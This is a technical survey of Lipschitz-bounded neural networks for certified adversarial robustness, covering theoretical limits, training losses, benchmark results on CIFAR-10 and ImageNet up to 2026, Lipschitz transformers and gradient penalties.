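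To certify radius r at all these corners, the output must be at most −r at the all-zero corner and at least r at each of the others. This requires d differences of at least 2r, so r is at most 1/(2d). But the two classes are 1 apart in ℓ∞ distance, and the 1-Lipschitz function max(x₁, …, x_d) − ½ certifies a radius of ½ at all of them. The network therefore reaches at most 1/d of the possible radius, which is half for two inputs and 1/3,072 for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image.

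The same bound on totals limits how closely a network can approximate the maximum. If the network's output is within e of the maximum at each of these corners, d of its differences must each be at least 1 − 2e. Those differences can total at most 1, so e is at least ½ − 1/(2d).

GroupSort networks avoid this limit because sorting compares units with one another. ℓ∞-distance networks, in which each unit outputs the ℓ∞ distance between its input and a learned vector, also avoid it. The result explains why a designer who wants ℓ∞ certificates cannot simply take an ℓ2 design and change the norm. However, OR on thousands of inputs is a worst case, and natural images may not require a similar function.

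### Whether the constraint itself costs accuracy

If the layers can produce every 1-Lipschitz function, accurate classification does not require steeper functions. Dividing all of a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes the network 1-Lipschitz without changing its predictions.

Louis Béthune and colleagues showed in *Pay attention to your loss* (2022) that a 1-Lipschitz function can reproduce any two-class classifier everywhere off its boundary, however intricate that boundary is. Let f(x) be the distance from x to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving x by some distance changes f by no more than that distance, so f is 1-Lipschitz, and its sign gives the class. Brau and colleagues add that this signed distance function gives the best possible certificate, one equal to the true distance to the boundary.

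An intricate decision boundary limits the certified radius. On a checkerboard with squares of side 0.01, the signed distance function classifies every square correctly, but no point is more than 0.005 from the boundary, so no certified radius can exceed 0.005.

Training can turn this reduction in radius into lower accuracy. With two classes, cross-entropy at an example with margin M is ln(1 + e^(−M)). A correct prediction with a margin of 0.01 has a loss of 0.688, barely below the 0.693 from assigning both classes equal probability. An unconstrained network can reduce that loss by multiplying its scores. A 1-Lipschitz network has to move the boundary away from most examples, and may misclassify a few difficult ones as a result. Béthune and colleagues therefore attribute the trade-off to the loss function, and a temperature that rescales the margins can adjust it. Lower accuracy in a trained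 1-Lipschitz network does not by itself show that the constraint excluded a better classifier.

### Separated classes

Accuracy and a useful radius are compatible if the classes are far enough apart. Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues proved a version of this in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). If any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier with a Lipschitz constant of 1/r around the data is correct throughout the ball of radius r around every input. With two classes, a constant that holds globally takes one line:

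f(x) = (distance to the nearest negative input − distance to the nearest positive input) / (2r)

Each distance is a 1-Lipschitz function of x, so their difference has Lipschitz constant at most 2, and f has Lipschitz constant at most 1/r. At a positive input, the second distance is zero and the first is at least 2r, so f is at least 1. Dividing this value by the bound on the Lipschitz constant gives a certified radius of at least r.

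Huster and colleagues had proved the same for finite datasets two years earlier, by placing a small cone over each training example. They also found that for 95% of the CIFAR-10 samples, the nearest image of another class was at least 4.58 away in ℓ2. For MNIST the distance was 4.06. Half the CIFAR-10 distance, 2.29, is about 16 times the usual test radius of 36/255.

These figures show that large certificates are possible on the training data, but they are much weaker evidence about new images. The function f labels every input by its nearest training example, and nearest-neighbour classifiers on raw pixels get most CIFAR-10 test images wrong. Huster and colleagues expected their construction to generalize poorly. Separation also depends on the sample, because images from different classes turn up closer together as a dataset grows, and some images are ambiguous even to people.

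### From local constants to a global one

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) proved in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* that local Lipschitz constants have no advantage over global ones in certifying a given finite set of points, even though a local constant is never larger than the global one. If one classifier's local constants certify radius ε at every point of the set, then there is another classifier that makes the same predictions on those points and certifies the same radius with its global constant. The paper also introduced GloRo, a training method that adds an extra class meaning "not certified" to the network's outputs.

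The proof first shows that any two certified points of different classes are more than 2ε apart. Otherwise, their midpoint would lie in both ε-balls and would need both labels. Each certified point then gets a cell containing everything nearer to it than to any other certified point. The walls between cells of different classes form a boundary, and every certified point is more than ε from it. The new classifier is the signed distance to this boundary divided by ε. Its global Lipschitz constant is at most 1/ε, and its absolute value at each certified point exceeds 1.

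Suppose one class has a point at 0 on the number line and the other has a point at 3. One possible score is −1 up to 1.495, rises linearly to 1 at 1.505, and stays at 1 after that. Its global Lipschitz constant is 200, which certifies a radius of only 0.005 at each point. Its local constant is zero within distance 1 of either point, so local certification succeeds at radius 1. The score x − 1.5 makes the same two predictions, but its global constant is 1, which certifies a radius of 1.5 at both points.

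The replacement has to match the original only on the chosen points. Elsewhere it is again a nearest-neighbour classifier and may lose whatever the original had learned about new inputs. The theorem also concerns the true global constant, whereas a certificate needs a computed one. Leino and colleagues concede that training may not find such functions and that the estimate of the constant may be too loose. The GroupSort density theorem partly resolves the second concern for two classes. Within a bounded region, a norm-constrained GroupSort network can approximate the signed distance as closely as desired. The certified points lie strictly more than ε from the boundary, so a close enough approximation keeps them certified. However, neither theorem bounds the size of the network needed.

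### The number of parameters

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke addressed size in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). They considered n training examples with d-dimensional inputs and partly random labels, and a network with p parameters that fits the labels more closely than the noise should allow. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the network's Lipschitz constant is then at least

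√(n·d/p)

About n parameters are generally enough to fit n labels. To fit them with a Lipschitz constant that stays moderate as the input dimension d grows, the network needs about n·d parameters.

A function with Lipschitz constant L typically stays within about L/√d of its average when its inputs are random vectors of length about 1 in a high dimension d. The probability that one fixed function like this matches n random labels is roughly e^(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly e^p distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to match only if p is at least about nd/L².

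The law is consistent with the separation argument, which fits any labels on separated points. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1 are about √2 apart, so placing a cone over each one gives a function with a Lipschitz constant of about √2, whatever the labels are. But that function has to store every training input, which takes n·d numbers, or about 154 million for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each.

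That figure is an order of magnitude at best, because the law omits constants and images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. The theorem's assumptions restrict it further:

- The inputs come from distributions on which Lipschitz functions concentrate around their average, or from a mixture of a limited number of them. Real images may not behave this way.
- The labels contain noise, and the network fits that noise. If the labels are clean, or if training stops at the noise level, the theorem gives no lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.
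- The parameters have bounded size, and small changes to them change the function only slightly.

The law predicts that a small 1-Lipschitz network will fail to fit noisy training labels with a useful margin. It does not limit the network's test accuracy, because predicting new data well does not require fitting the noise. Huster and colleagues had observed underfitting rather than overfitting. When they penalised the layerwise bound, certificates on training and test images were similar, and extra capacity or longer training did not noticeably improve the training certificates. However, they used plain ReLU networks, so the underfitting may have come from the architecture as much as from the number of parameters.

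### What training finds

Training can fail to find a function that a network is able to represent. Anil and colleagues trained three-layer networks to estimate the Wasserstein distance between real MNIST digits and generated ones. A 1-Lipschitz network's estimate cannot exceed the true distance, so a higher value is better. With MaxMin activations, spectral normalization reached 1.36 and orthonormal weights reached 2.16. Spectral normalization permits every matrix that the orthonormal constraint permits, so the best network it allowed was at least as good. Anil and colleagues found that training with spectral normalization rarely produced weight matrices whose singular values were all equal to 1, even though the constraint allowed them.

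## What a global constraint costs in accuracy

A 1-Lipschitz network cannot lower its cross-entropy loss by scaling up its scores, as an unconstrained network can. Suppose an input lies at distance 1 from the decision boundary, about seven times the usual CIFAR-10 test radius. The margin between the top two scores is zero at the boundary and grows by at most √2 per unit of distance, so it is at most 1.41 at the input. With two classes, the loss there cannot fall below ln(1 + e^(−1.41)), or about 0.22.

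This floor matters because it keeps the gradient from vanishing on examples that are already safe. As the margin M grows, cross-entropy falls at the rate 1/(1 + e^M), which is 0.5 at the boundary and still 0.20 at a margin of 1.41. The gradient with respect to the margin is therefore 40% as large for an example already safe at seven times the test radius as for one on the boundary. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.1 raises the effective margin to 14.1, so the loss can fall below one millionth and the safe example has almost no influence on training.

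### Offset and temperature

Brau and colleagues give the loss that many Lipschitz-bounded networks use:

ℓ = t · CrossEntropy(softmax((F(x) − m·e_y)/t), y)

Here t is the temperature, m is an offset and e_y is a vector with a 1 for the true class y and zeros elsewhere. The loss subtracts m from the true class's score, so that score must exceed every other score by at least m before the example counts as correct. A typical choice of m is the margin needed to certify a radius of ε. For a 1-Lipschitz network, this margin is √2·ε, or about 0.2 at a radius of 36/255.

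With two classes, the loss is t·ln(1 + e^((m − M)/t)), and its derivative with respect to an example's margin has magnitude 1/(1 + e^((M − m)/t)). The table shows this magnitude for an offset of 0.2.

| Margin | Status at radius 36/255 | Pull at t = 0.1 | Pull at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | Misclassified | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | Correct, not certified | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | Certified | 0.05 | 0.43 |

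At a low temperature, training concentrates on examples that lack a certificate. At a high temperature, it also keeps enlarging margins that are already sufficient. Brau and colleagues report the same trade-off in practice, where a higher temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed images) by a larger amount.

Two CIFAR-10 networks from 2022 show how large the difference can be. Hu and colleagues quote a clean accuracy of 78.5% for a large CPL network and 71.6% for a large AOL network, whose designers introduced the temperature into this loss. Their certified accuracies are almost equal at 36/255 (64.4% and 64.0%), but at 108/255 AOL certifies 49.0% and CPL only 33.0%. A comparison at 36/255 alone would miss this gap. The networks differ in their layers as well as their losses, so the temperature may not explain the whole difference.

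### Training on the certificate itself

GloRo's extra "not certified" class wins whenever the prediction lacks a certificate. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, give its score as

F_⊥(x) = max over i ≠ j of { Fᵢ(x) + ε·K_ji }, with K_ji = ‖w_j − w_i‖·K

where j is the predicted class, w_i is the last layer's weight vector for class i, and K is the layerwise bound for everything before the last layer. For example, suppose the top two scores are 0.9 and 0.6 and ε·K_ji is 0.2. The extra class scores 0.8, so the prediction stands. If the runner-up scores 0.75, the extra class scores 0.95 and the network abstains. Training applies cross-entropy to all the outputs, including the extra one, so the loss rises if the layer norms grow faster than the margins.

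The pairwise constant K_ji can also certify a larger radius than the general formula. If two weight vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, their difference has length √2, as in the general formula. If they are 60° apart, their difference has length 1, so the certified radius is 41% larger for the same margin.

The extra class depends only on the runner-up class, which keeps changing during training. In the first 100 epochs, Hu and colleagues found that the runner-up changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of training images on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and for about 10% on CIFAR-10. Their replacement, EMMA, adds an offset to every wrong class at once. If a wrong class is ahead of the true one, its offset is zero and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. If it is behind, but by too little to certify radius ε, the offset raises its score to tie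 with the true class. Once the network has certified radius ε against that class, the offset stops growing. The loss therefore encourages a correct prediction first and robustness afterwards. Compared with an earlier GloRo loss, EMMA raised certified accuracy from 28.8% to 30.3% on Tiny-ImageNet but only from 66.2% to 66.3% on CIFAR-10.

Logit annealing, the loss that Lai and colleagues designed for BRONet, weakens the incentive to enlarge margins that are already well above the target. The network can then use its limited capacity on examples whose margins are closer to the target. This should help at the target radius but help less, or even do some harm, at larger radii.

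The choice of training radius has a larger effect than any of these refinements. Hu and colleagues trained the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt twice on ImageNet, each time using radii up to 1.5 times the one they meant to test. Clean accuracy was 57.0% when the test radius was 36/255 and 41.0% when it was 1. The second model's certified accuracy at radius 1 was 22.4%.

### The record from 2021 to 2026

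The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, both in percent. "Generated" means that the training data included additional images generated by a diffusion model. Hu and colleagues introduced LiResNet in 2023. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2024) introduced its successor, CHORD LiResNet.

| Network | Parameters | Generated | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet |
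|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo (2021) | 2M | No | 77.0 / 58.4 | – | 35.5 / 22.4 | – |
| LiResNet (2023) | 49M (ImageNet 86M) | No | 81.3 / 66.9 | 55.2 / 38.3 | 44.6 / 30.6 | 45.6 / 35.0 |
| LiResNet (2023) | 49M | Yes | 82.1 / 70.1 | 55.5 / 41.5 | 46.7 / 33.6 | – |
| CHORD LiResNet (2024) | 83M | Yes | 87.0 / 78.1 | 62.1 / 50.1 | 48.4 / 37.0 | 49.0 / 38.3 |
| BRONet (2025) | 68M to 86M | No | 81.6 / 70.6 | 54.3 / 40.2 | 41.2 / 29.0 | 49.3 / 37.6 |
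| BRONet (2025) | 68M (ImageNet 86M) | Yes | 87.2 / 78.3 | 61.6 / 49.1 | – | 52.3 / 40.7 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256M (ImageNet 2B) | No | 85.0 / 73.2 | 57.4 / 44.1 | 45.5 / 35.0 | 57.0 / 41.2 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 512M | Yes | 92.7 / 81.7 | 63.6 / 55.2 | – | – |

Some of these entries differ between papers. The 2023 paper reports 60.0% certified accuracy for GloRo on CIFAR-10 instead of 58.4%, and the LipNeXt paper lists 51 million parameters for the 2023 ImageNet network instead of 86 million.

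In five years, the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in this table rose by 23 points, and clean accuracy rose too. Progress on ImageNet since 2025 has been slow relative to the growth in model size. LipNeXt is more than 20 times the size of BRONet, but its certified accuracy is only half a point higher than that of BRONet trained with generated images. Its clean accuracy is 4.7 points higher, and it was trained without generated images, so adding them might widen the gap.

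Certified accuracy still falls quickly as the radius grows. The largest CIFAR-10 network certifies 81.7% of test images at 36/255, 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. As of October 2026, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) still names Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing as the two leading approaches to certified ℓ2 robustness.

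Certified results also depend on correct code and exact arithmetic. In 2024, Hu and colleagues found that the public code for SLL layers was not 1-Lipschitz, and they corrected it for their comparison. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives counterexamples in which rounding breaks a certificate that is valid in real arithmetic. An adversary who controls the weights can produce false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. This is a reason to distrust certificates for models from untrusted suppliers, but it is not evidence that rounding has shifted the averages in the table.

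### The gap to other models

How much clean accuracy a constrained network loses depends heavily on the dataset. The standard wide residual network that Cisse and colleagues trained in 2017 reached 95.6% on CIFAR-10 and 79.7% on CIFAR-100. LipNeXt trained without generated images scores 11 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 22 points lower on CIFAR-100. Adding generated images reduces the gaps to 3 and 16 points, though the older network was trained without them.

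On Tiny-ImageNet, the 2024 paper reports 82% accuracy for an unconstrained ResNeXt and 48.4% for CHORD LiResNet. This comparison is less even because the ResNeXt had learned its features from 940 million outside photographs, so the constraint accounts for only part of the gap of about 34 points.

Only part of the drop from clean to certified accuracy represents real fragility. Hu and colleagues attacked CHORD LiResNet with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, using the same norm and radii as their certificates. On CIFAR-10 at 36/255, the network classified 82.3% of the images correctly under attack and certified 78.1%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. The attacks account for 4.7 of the 8.9 points between clean and certified accuracy. At 108/255 the interval is much wider, from 53.5% to 69.6%. A loose certificate or adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed may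 account for much of that interval.

People usually quote 74% on CIFAR-10 for adversarial training. In their tutorial, Brau and colleagues cite it as the best empirical result, from a model trained with 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The 74% cannot be ranked against LipNeXt's 81.7% because it is accuracy under attack, not certified accuracy, and the tutorial doesn't give the attack's norm or radius.

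Randomized smoothing allows a closer comparison. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. A clear majority certifies an ℓ2 radius around the input. The table compares CHORD LiResNet with the best smoothing result that Hu and colleagues list at each radius on CIFAR-10. Each entry gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

| ℓ2 radius | CHORD LiResNet | Best smoothing result |
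|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 87.0 / 69.5 | 91.2 / 79.3 |
| 0.5 | 74.3 / 52.2 | 91.2 / 65.5 |
| 0.75 | 70.0 / 41.7 | 80.1 / 51.9 |
| 1.0 | 68.1 / 35.1 | 56.1 / 39.8 |

Smoothing was ahead at every radius, but its guarantee is weaker because there is typically a 0.1% chance that a certificate is false. It is also far slower to compute. According to the 2023 paper, certifying one image at that error rate takes 100,000 extra passes through the network, so researchers usually test smoothing on a small sample of ImageNet. A LiResNet can certify all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in less than a minute.

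This comparison also bears on whether the constraint itself causes the loss of accuracy, because smoothing imposes a global Lipschitz constraint too, as Brau and colleagues point out. Applying the inverse of the Gaussian cumulative distribution function to the smoothed probability of a class gives a score with Lipschitz constant at most 1/σ over the whole input space, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This holds whatever the original classifier was. Some globally constrained classifiers therefore do better on CIFAR-10 than CHORD LiResNet did, so at least part of its shortfall must come from the network's design, training or data.

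### Capacity

Early Lipschitz-bounded networks underfitted, and making them deeper did not help. Hu and colleagues found in 2023 that the certified accuracy of a plain convolutional network on CIFAR-10 fell from 64.0% with 6 blocks to 59.2% with 12, and that the network failed to train with 18. An ordinary residual network stayed at about 60% at all three depths.

Their explanation is that the loose bound on residual blocks compounds with depth, so training has to make the network much smoother than the certificate should require. LiResNet reduces each residual branch to a single convolution and places the nonlinear activations between blocks. Each block, x + conv(x), is then one linear map, and power iteration can estimate its norm directly, without adding two separate bounds. With this change, certified accuracy rose from 65.5% with 6 blocks to 66.6% with 18.

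Even LiResNet gained little beyond a dozen blocks, and the 2024 paper reports that it still lacked the capacity to overfit CIFAR-10's training set. Hu and colleagues added capacity at the end of the network instead, where wide dense layers supply millions of parameters for little computation. Their step-by-step results start from 70.0% certified accuracy:

- Eight dense layers added 3.4 points. Another eight added only 0.3, so the final network omits them.
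- Orthogonal weights in the dense layers, in two steps, added 2.2 points.
- A better supply of generated images added 2.5 points.

Parameters therefore contributed more to the gain than any other single factor, but did not account for most of it. The type of dense layer mattered less. Seven alternatives in the same network scored between 75.4% and 78.1%.

LipNeXt extends the trend to much larger networks. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, its certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 22.9% with 64 million parameters to 30.0% with a billion, or about 1.8 points for each doubling of parameters. Clean accuracy rose from 40.5% to 51.7%. Width accounted for all of this increase. At a fixed width, certified accuracy stopped improving between 64 and 128 layers.

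On the smaller datasets, capacity is not the only limit on accuracy. Without generated images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.5% to 85.0%, and its certified accuracy at 36/255 from 71.2% to 73.2%. But at 108/255, certified accuracy fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. Even larger networks gained clean accuracy but lost certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues attribute this loss to robust overfitting, in which the network achieves large margins on the training images but not on new ones.

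### Data

Generated images help certified training much more than one would expect from their quality. The 2024 paper varied the mix of real and generated images in each batch and measured certified accuracy at 36/255.

| Real to generated | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 69.2 | 39.0 |
| 1 : 1 | 76.5 | 48.5 |
| 1 : 3 | 78.1 | 50.1 |
| Generated only | 75.4 | 47.6 |

Training on generated images alone beat training on real images alone by 6 points on CIFAR-10 and almost 9 on CIFAR-100, although the generator had learned from the same real images. Hu and colleagues suggest that generated images are easier on average. A network short of capacity uses much of it on outliers and on images near the decision boundary, which it could not certify anyway. Adding easy images reduces the share of these difficult ones.

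Two years later, the LipNeXt paper gave a different reason for using generated images, namely that a large network overfits a small dataset. A shortage of capacity is plausible for the 2024 network, which improved with almost every increase in parameters, but a shortage of data is more plausible for LipNeXt, whose certified accuracy fell as it grew until generated images were added. With them, going from 256 to 512 million parameters improved certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at all three radii.

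The generators learned only from each dataset's own training images, but outside data influenced which generated images were used in the 2024 experiments. Hu and colleagues scored each image with the ResNeXt trained on 940 million outside photographs and discarded the lowest-scoring 20%. This filter added less than half a point on CIFAR-10 and about one point on CIFAR-100, so it explains little of the improvement.

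According to Brau and colleagues, *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2025) estimated that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 points of certified accuracy. At that rate, matching the 9 points that generated images added in 2024 would take between three and four times as much data. Going from 70% to 90% would take 16 times as much data if the trend held that far, though it must eventually flatten because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

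Adversarial training, like training with a global constraint, has diminishing returns to scale. Brau and colleagues cite a scaling law by which raising the 74% result to its plateau of about 90% would take on the order of 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as reaching 74% took.

The labels may account for some of the remaining shortfall. The 2023 paper notes that ImageNet contains mislabelled photographs and many that show several objects. The network must favour one label by a wide margin, even when a picture shows both a dog and a cat and neither label is clearly better.

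### Transformers with enforced bounds

None of the networks in the record uses attention, which in its usual form has no global Lipschitz constant. The 2023 paper also reports results for vision transformers with Lipschitz versions of attention. These were less robust than LiResNets, and the paper suggests that the bounds on attention may have been too loose.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) tested this cost on language models in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. Accuracy here is the share of next tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model predicts correctly. Each of the N residual layers in a model outputs a weighted average of its input and its branch's output, with weights (N − 1)/N and 1/N. Attention divides its dot products by the dimension d instead of √d. This scaling and limits on the size of the token vectors together give attention a finite Lipschitz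 bound. The models have no layer normalization.

After every update, the training algorithm also limits the weight norms. One method, the spectral soft cap, replaces each singular value s by s − αs³, then applies s + αs³ to the result. This shrinks large values and hardly changes small ones. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 1 falls to 0.973, while one of 0.2 stays at 0.200. The method relies on Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a known maximum spectral norm, so the algorithm can set α to remove at least as much as an update can add.

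On small problems, the constraint reduced accuracy only slightly. A transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2, trained on Shakespeare's text, reached 60% accuracy and a lower loss than a published baseline, although Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may have been poorly tuned. On CIFAR-10, they compared two small image classifiers with the same clean accuracy of 45% but bounds of 15 and 7,619. The classifier with the bound of 15 kept more of its accuracy under attack.

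The cost was much higher for transformers with 145 million parameters trained on text from the internet.

| Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard transformer) | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2 |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5 |

The Lipschitz bound of 10 held throughout training, but accuracy was little more than half the baseline's. Matching the baseline took four times as much text and a bound so large that any certificate based on it would be useless. The bound grew so much because weight norms above 1 compound with depth.

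On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the model with the 10²⁶⁴ bound had a largest internal activation of 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard transformer. It was operating far from the worst case, so the bound does not mean that the model is unusually sensitive. The constraint also made training more stable, since the same architecture diverged without weight limits or normalization. These bounds apply to changes in the internal vectors that represent tokens, measured by the largest root-mean-square change in any one token, so a bound of 10 here is not comparable with an ℓ2 bound of 10 on the pixels of an image.

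## Penalties at training points and what they bound

A local penalty avoids astronomically large worst-case bounds because it measures the slope of the actual function at chosen inputs. The training algorithm minimises

average loss on the training examples + λ·E[‖J(x)‖²]

where E is the average over a chosen distribution of points and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints*, give a more general form for a function f with one output, which penalises (‖∇f(x)‖² − K²)². With K = 0 the penalty pushes the gradient towards zero, and with a positive K it pushes the gradient's norm towards K. A one-sided variant penalises only norms above K. Sapkota and Bhattarai (2021), in *Input Invex Neural Network*, point out that such penalties cannot constrain the gradient exactly, because each is only one term in the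 loss and training can trade it against the others.

Training with the penalty takes a second backward pass. The first pass gives the gradient of the output with respect to the input, and the second differentiates the squared norm of that gradient with respect to the weights. Miyato and colleagues count this as a whole extra round of forward and backward propagation, which makes the penalty slower than spectral normalization with one step of power iteration.

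With ten classes, the Jacobian J has ten rows, and each row needs its own backward pass. Random vectors can be used to estimate its Frobenius norm with fewer passes. If the entries of v are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of ‖Jv‖² is the squared Frobenius norm of J. *Unrolled gradients in disguise* (Janvier and Meunier, 2026) uses this estimate to stabilise networks that simulate physical systems. For a classifier, multiplying from the other side is more convenient, since one backward pass gives vᵀJ. With ten classes, the Frobenius norm is at most √10, or about 3.2, times the spectral norm.

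Some penalties use the gradient of the loss instead of the Jacobian. Because cross-entropy flattens as the margin grows, training can shrink such a penalty by enlarging the margins without making the function flatter. With two classes and a margin of 10, the loss gradient is 0.000045 times the margin's gradient.

A penalty on the whole network's Jacobian allows individual layers to have large norms if other layers compensate at the penalised points. The ten diagonal pairs with a layerwise bound of a million have a Jacobian norm of at most 1 at every input. Rosca and colleagues observed this freedom in a four-layer network trained on "two moons", a set of points forming two interlocking crescents in the plane. The gradient penalty hardly restricted the layers' spectral norms, and the network fitted the data well. Spectral normalization with a limit of 1 fitted the data badly, but raising the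 limit to 10 or enlarging the data's scale gave a much better fit. The poor fit therefore came from a limit that was too low for the scale of the data, not from constraining the layers as such.

### Choosing the points

The simplest choice is to penalise the gradient at the training examples. Another is to penalise it at noisy copies of them. *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017) describes DRAGAN, a method for training image generators that applies the penalty at points around the real data.

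Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, chose interpolations. They were training a critic D, a network that estimates the Wasserstein distance between real and generated images and therefore has to be 1-Lipschitz. They proved that the best critic has a gradient of norm 1 along straight lines between matched pairs of real and generated points. Enforcing the condition everywhere is intractable, so they pick a real image, a generated image and a random point z on the line between them, and add

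10·(‖∇D(z)‖ − 1)²

Training uses random pairs instead of matched ones, so the theorem motivates this choice of points but doesn't fully justify it. Gulrajani and colleagues also removed batch normalization from the critic because, during training, it makes each output depend on every image in the batch, while the penalty treats each input's gradient separately. Batch normalization causes the same problem in a classifier. But a robust classifier doesn't need small gradients raised to 1, so K = 0 or the one-sided form suits it better.

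The fourth choice is to run an attack inside the perturbation ball and penalise the gradient at the point it finds. This is closely related to adversarial training. For a very small radius ε, an attacker can raise the loss by at most about ε times the norm of the loss gradient, so adversarial training at that radius is a gradient penalty. At larger radii the two differ, and the attack can reach steep regions that can't be predicted from the gradient at the training example.

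The penalty acts directly only at the points the designer picks. Miyato and colleagues objected in 2018 that such penalties cannot regularise a function outside the region occupied by the data and the generated images, except by heuristic means. *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) raises the same objection to using interpolations, which leave significant parts of the space unexamined. Miyato and colleagues also noted that the penalised points move because the generated images change during training, and they found that a high learning rate could destabilise Gulrajani and colleagues' method. The objection about moving points doesn't apply to a penalty at a classifier's training examples, which are fixed, but it could apply to attacked points.

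The reply to the first objection is that a model's sensitivity needs to be controlled only where inputs occur. Natural images make up a tiny part of the space of possible images, and Rosca and colleagues argue that constraining the whole space needlessly forces the function to be smooth where there are no data. In *Learning Globally Smooth Functions on Manifolds*, Cerviño, Chamon and colleagues (2022) raise the same concern about networks that are smooth by construction.

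### A penalty on attention's softmax

Dot-product attention has no finite global constant, so a local penalty is one of the few ways to limit its sensitivity without redesigning it. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, bound the Jacobian norm of one attention head at an input X by

‖V‖·(‖P‖ + 2·‖X‖²·‖A‖·s)

Here V is the value matrix, P is the matrix of attention weights, and A combines the query and key matrices. The factor s is the largest spectral norm of the softmax Jacobian, diag(p) − ppᵀ, over the rows p of P.

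They prove that this spectral norm is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two largest weights in the row. This bound reaches its maximum of ½ when two tokens share all the attention equally. It approaches zero when one token receives nearly all the attention, and is also small when the attention spreads evenly over many tokens. For the weights (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the bound is 0.135.

The JaSMin penalty takes the largest value of this expression in each head and adds up the logarithms of these maxima over all heads and layers. It uses only the attention weights from the forward pass, so it needs no second backward pass. On CIFAR-100, one version raised a vision transformer's accuracy under ℓ∞ perturbations of 2/255 from 27.5% to 32.6% against a four-step attack, but only from 2.1% to 3.6% against AutoAttack.

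Training can lower this penalty by making the dot products larger, which concentrates the attention on one token. Suppose there are two tokens and the weight on the first is 1/(1 + e^(−cu)), where u is a feature of the input. Raising c from 1 to 10 cuts the slope at u = 1 from 0.20 to 0.0005 but raises the slope at u = 0 from 0.25 to 2.5. If the training input is at u = 1, attention becomes less sensitive to u there but more sensitive near u = 0. The bound contains ‖A‖, which would grow with c, but JaSMin doesn't penalise that factor.

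### Inside the ball and far from the data

"Away from the data" can mean elsewhere in the perturbation ball around a training point, or far from every training point, as with random noise. Training can leave the model's sensitivity uncontrolled at the far inputs if the deployed model never receives them, but it needs to control sensitivity throughout the ball because an attacker deliberately picks inputs there that would not occur naturally.

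Cerviño and colleagues treat the data as lying on a manifold, a low-dimensional curved surface within the input space, and control the slope only along that surface. If the data lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, the function x + 100y has a slope of 1 along the data and 100 at right angles to them. Their method would control only the first slope, but an attacker would use the second. An ordinary gradient penalty includes both because it uses the full gradient.

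New test images come from the same source as the training images but usually lie outside every training ball. A penalty makes the function flatter at test images only to the extent that its effect generalizes, just as training accuracy must generalize.

### A cliff beside a training point

A penalty can be zero at every training point while the decision boundary runs right beside one of them. Suppose that there are two training points, 0 with target −1 and 1 with target +1. A network with two hidden ReLU units can compute

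f(x) = −1 + 100·ReLU(x − 0.04) − 100·ReLU(x − 0.06)

This function is −1 up to 0.04, rises to +1 at 0.06 and stays there. It fits both training points exactly and its gradient is zero at both, so the penalty is also zero. But its slope reaches 100 between 0.04 and 0.06, and the boundary lies only 0.05 from the first training point.

The straight line 2x − 1 fits the same two points and puts the boundary at 0.5, as far from both as possible. Its slope is 2 everywhere, so its average squared gradient is 4. The training objective is therefore lower for the cliff than for the line, however large λ is. If training reaches the cliff, the penalty does not move the weights away from it, because both hidden units are off at x = 0 and their slopes cancel at x = 1, which makes the penalty's derivative with respect to every weight zero.

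A global constraint has the opposite effect. With a Lipschitz limit of 2, the line is the only function between the two points that fits both, because the output must change by 2 over a distance of 1, which is the most the limit allows. A penalty on the layers' norms would also penalize the cliff, whose layerwise bound is 200.

The choice of points changes the result completely in this example. The table gives the average squared slope for each choice.

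| Points where the penalty measures the slope | Cliff | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Training points | 0 | 4 |
| Random points within 0.03 of a training point | 0 | 4 |
| Random points within 0.1 of a training point | 500 | 4 |
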